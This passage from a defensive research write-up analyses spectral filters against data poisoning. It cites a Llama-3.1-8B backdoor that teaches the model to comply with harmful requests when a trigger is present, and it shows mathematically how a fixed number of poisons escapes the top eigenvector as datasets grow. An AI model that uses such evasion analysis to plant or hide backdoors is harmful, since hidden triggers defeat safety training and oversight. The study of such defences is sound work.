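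In a smaller test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, the filter left 0.043% poison for the grammatical trigger with both 10 and 50 eigenvectors. The attack then succeeded 100% of the time with 10 eigenvectors and 50% of the time with 50. Either the attack's success depends on which poisoned examples remain, or the measurements are noisy. Reported rates such as 12.5%, 25% and 50% suggest few test examples.

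The code study also can't show whether the number of remaining poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, because all its settings use the same dataset, so the two rise and fall together. Souly and colleagues varied them separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, to refuse harmful requests, and added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on attack success.

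If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, the recall a filter needs depends on how many there were to begin with. Suppose a model tolerates 100 poisoned documents, which were too few to plant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments. A filter then needs 90% recall against 1,000 poisoned documents and 99% against 10,000. The same recall can therefore be enough when 1% of a dataset is poisoned and too low when 10% is.

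### A constant number of poisons in a growing dataset

A constant number of poisons is bad news for the top eigenvector. When the poisoned share is small, the BBP threshold corresponds to about √(dn)/s² poisoned points. If the number of poisons is fixed at m, the separation must therefore satisfy

s² > √(dn)/m.

The separation the defender needs grows with the fourth root of the amount of data. The table applies this to 250 poisoned examples and 4,096-dimensional representations, as in Llama-3.1-8B. It uses the exact ℓ = ε(1 − ε)s² because 250 examples are not a small share of the smallest dataset.

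| Clean examples | Poisoned share | Separation at the BBP threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 9.0 |

With 100,000 clean examples, the poison can lie almost 9 standard deviations away without affecting the top eigenvector, even though a defender who knew Δ could separate the groups almost perfectly at that distance. The poison affects the top eigenvector only if the dataset size n is below about m²s⁴/d, which is about 9,500 examples for 250 poisons at a separation of 5.

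It is an open question whether the separation stays the same as clean data is added. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that models learn the trigger about equally well, but backdoors that work equally well can have different internal representations.

Pretraining is a far harder case. The 250 poisoned documents in those experiments averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments). If clean documents are about as long, the largest model's 260 billion training tokens amount to roughly 155 million documents. With 4,096 dimensions again, the threshold separation is about 56 for that model and 26 for the smallest, which has about 7 million documents.

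This also assumes isotropic noise. A dataset of 155 million documents surely contains many groups of 250 or more similar documents, such as copies of a licence or pages from one website. Any such group that lies as far from the mean as the poison produces an eigenvalue at least as large. The poison's eigenvector could therefore rank thousands of places down, where a filter using the top ten or fifty eigenvectors would miss it.

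Splitting the data into smaller parts helps only if the poison stays in one part. If the defender can isolate a hundredth of the data that still contains all the poison, the required s² falls by a factor of 10. Processing each label separately has this effect for images. A random split into 100 parts also divides the poison, so the required s² in each part rises by a factor of 10.

### Cutting by score instead of by count

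The 1.5ε rule needs an estimate of ε, and researchers still often take that estimate from the attack itself. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which tests backdoors in spiking neural networks, computes the removal budget from the pool of examples given to the filter. In one test, the pool held 592 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones, so 16.5% of it was poisoned, although the attack's nominal rate was 10%. A defender using 1.5 times the nominal rate would have removed 539 examples, too few to catch all the poison even with a perfect ranking.

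Some filters from 2026 use a cut-off based on the scores, as the tail rules of 2016 and 2017 did. *SCRUB-FL* flags every point whose projection is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for its label. This rule needs no estimate of ε, but it works much like removing a fixed number of points. If a label has no poison and the scores are normally distributed, it flags 6.7% of the points. With 5% poison and a gap of 4, it flags 6.2% and has a recall of 96%.

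The rule also breaks down when poison is common, because the poison inflates the standard deviation. For a very large gap, the standard deviation is about g√(ε(1 − ε)), and the poisoned mean lies (1 − ε)g above the overall mean. The poisoned mean exceeds a cut-off of κ standard deviations only if

ε < 1/(1 + κ²),

which is 31% for κ = 1.5. Above that share, the rule misses most of the poison, however far away it lies.

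This limit matters in the tests of *SCRUB-FL*, where malicious participants poison 30% of their local data. If a participant has ten equally common labels and adds that much poison to one of them, about three-quarters of the examples with that label are poisoned. The defence also flags points by clustering, and uses the flagged points to train a generator of suspicious examples instead of deleting them. Its low attack success rates, about 4% on average, therefore don't test the cut-off alone.

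*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters image-text pairs without using an eigenvector. It ranks the examples in five ways, based on signs such as repeated phrases and images whose neighbours have very different captions. Poisoned examples tend to rank high in several of these lists. The method uses the point where this agreement drops off to set an initial cut-off, which it then refines.

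Across 19 attacks, the method removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples, without an estimate of the poisoning rate. At 1% poison, these averages would mean about 6.3 removals per poisoned example, so the method achieves its high recall by removing many more examples than the 1.5ε rule does. It also removes examples from datasets that contain no poison. Tamang ran controls without poison because a filter that combined eigenvector scores with clustering also flagged clean images.

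*GradSentry* (2026) filters fine-tuning data for language models by scoring each example on the spectrum of its own gradient, rather than along a direction shared by all examples. The BBP threshold doesn't apply to this score because it doesn't rely on a common eigenvector estimated from contaminated data. Recall was 100% at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. At rates up to 5%, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82%. With perfect recall, this corresponds to a precision of about 70%, or about 1.4 examples removed for each poisoned one.
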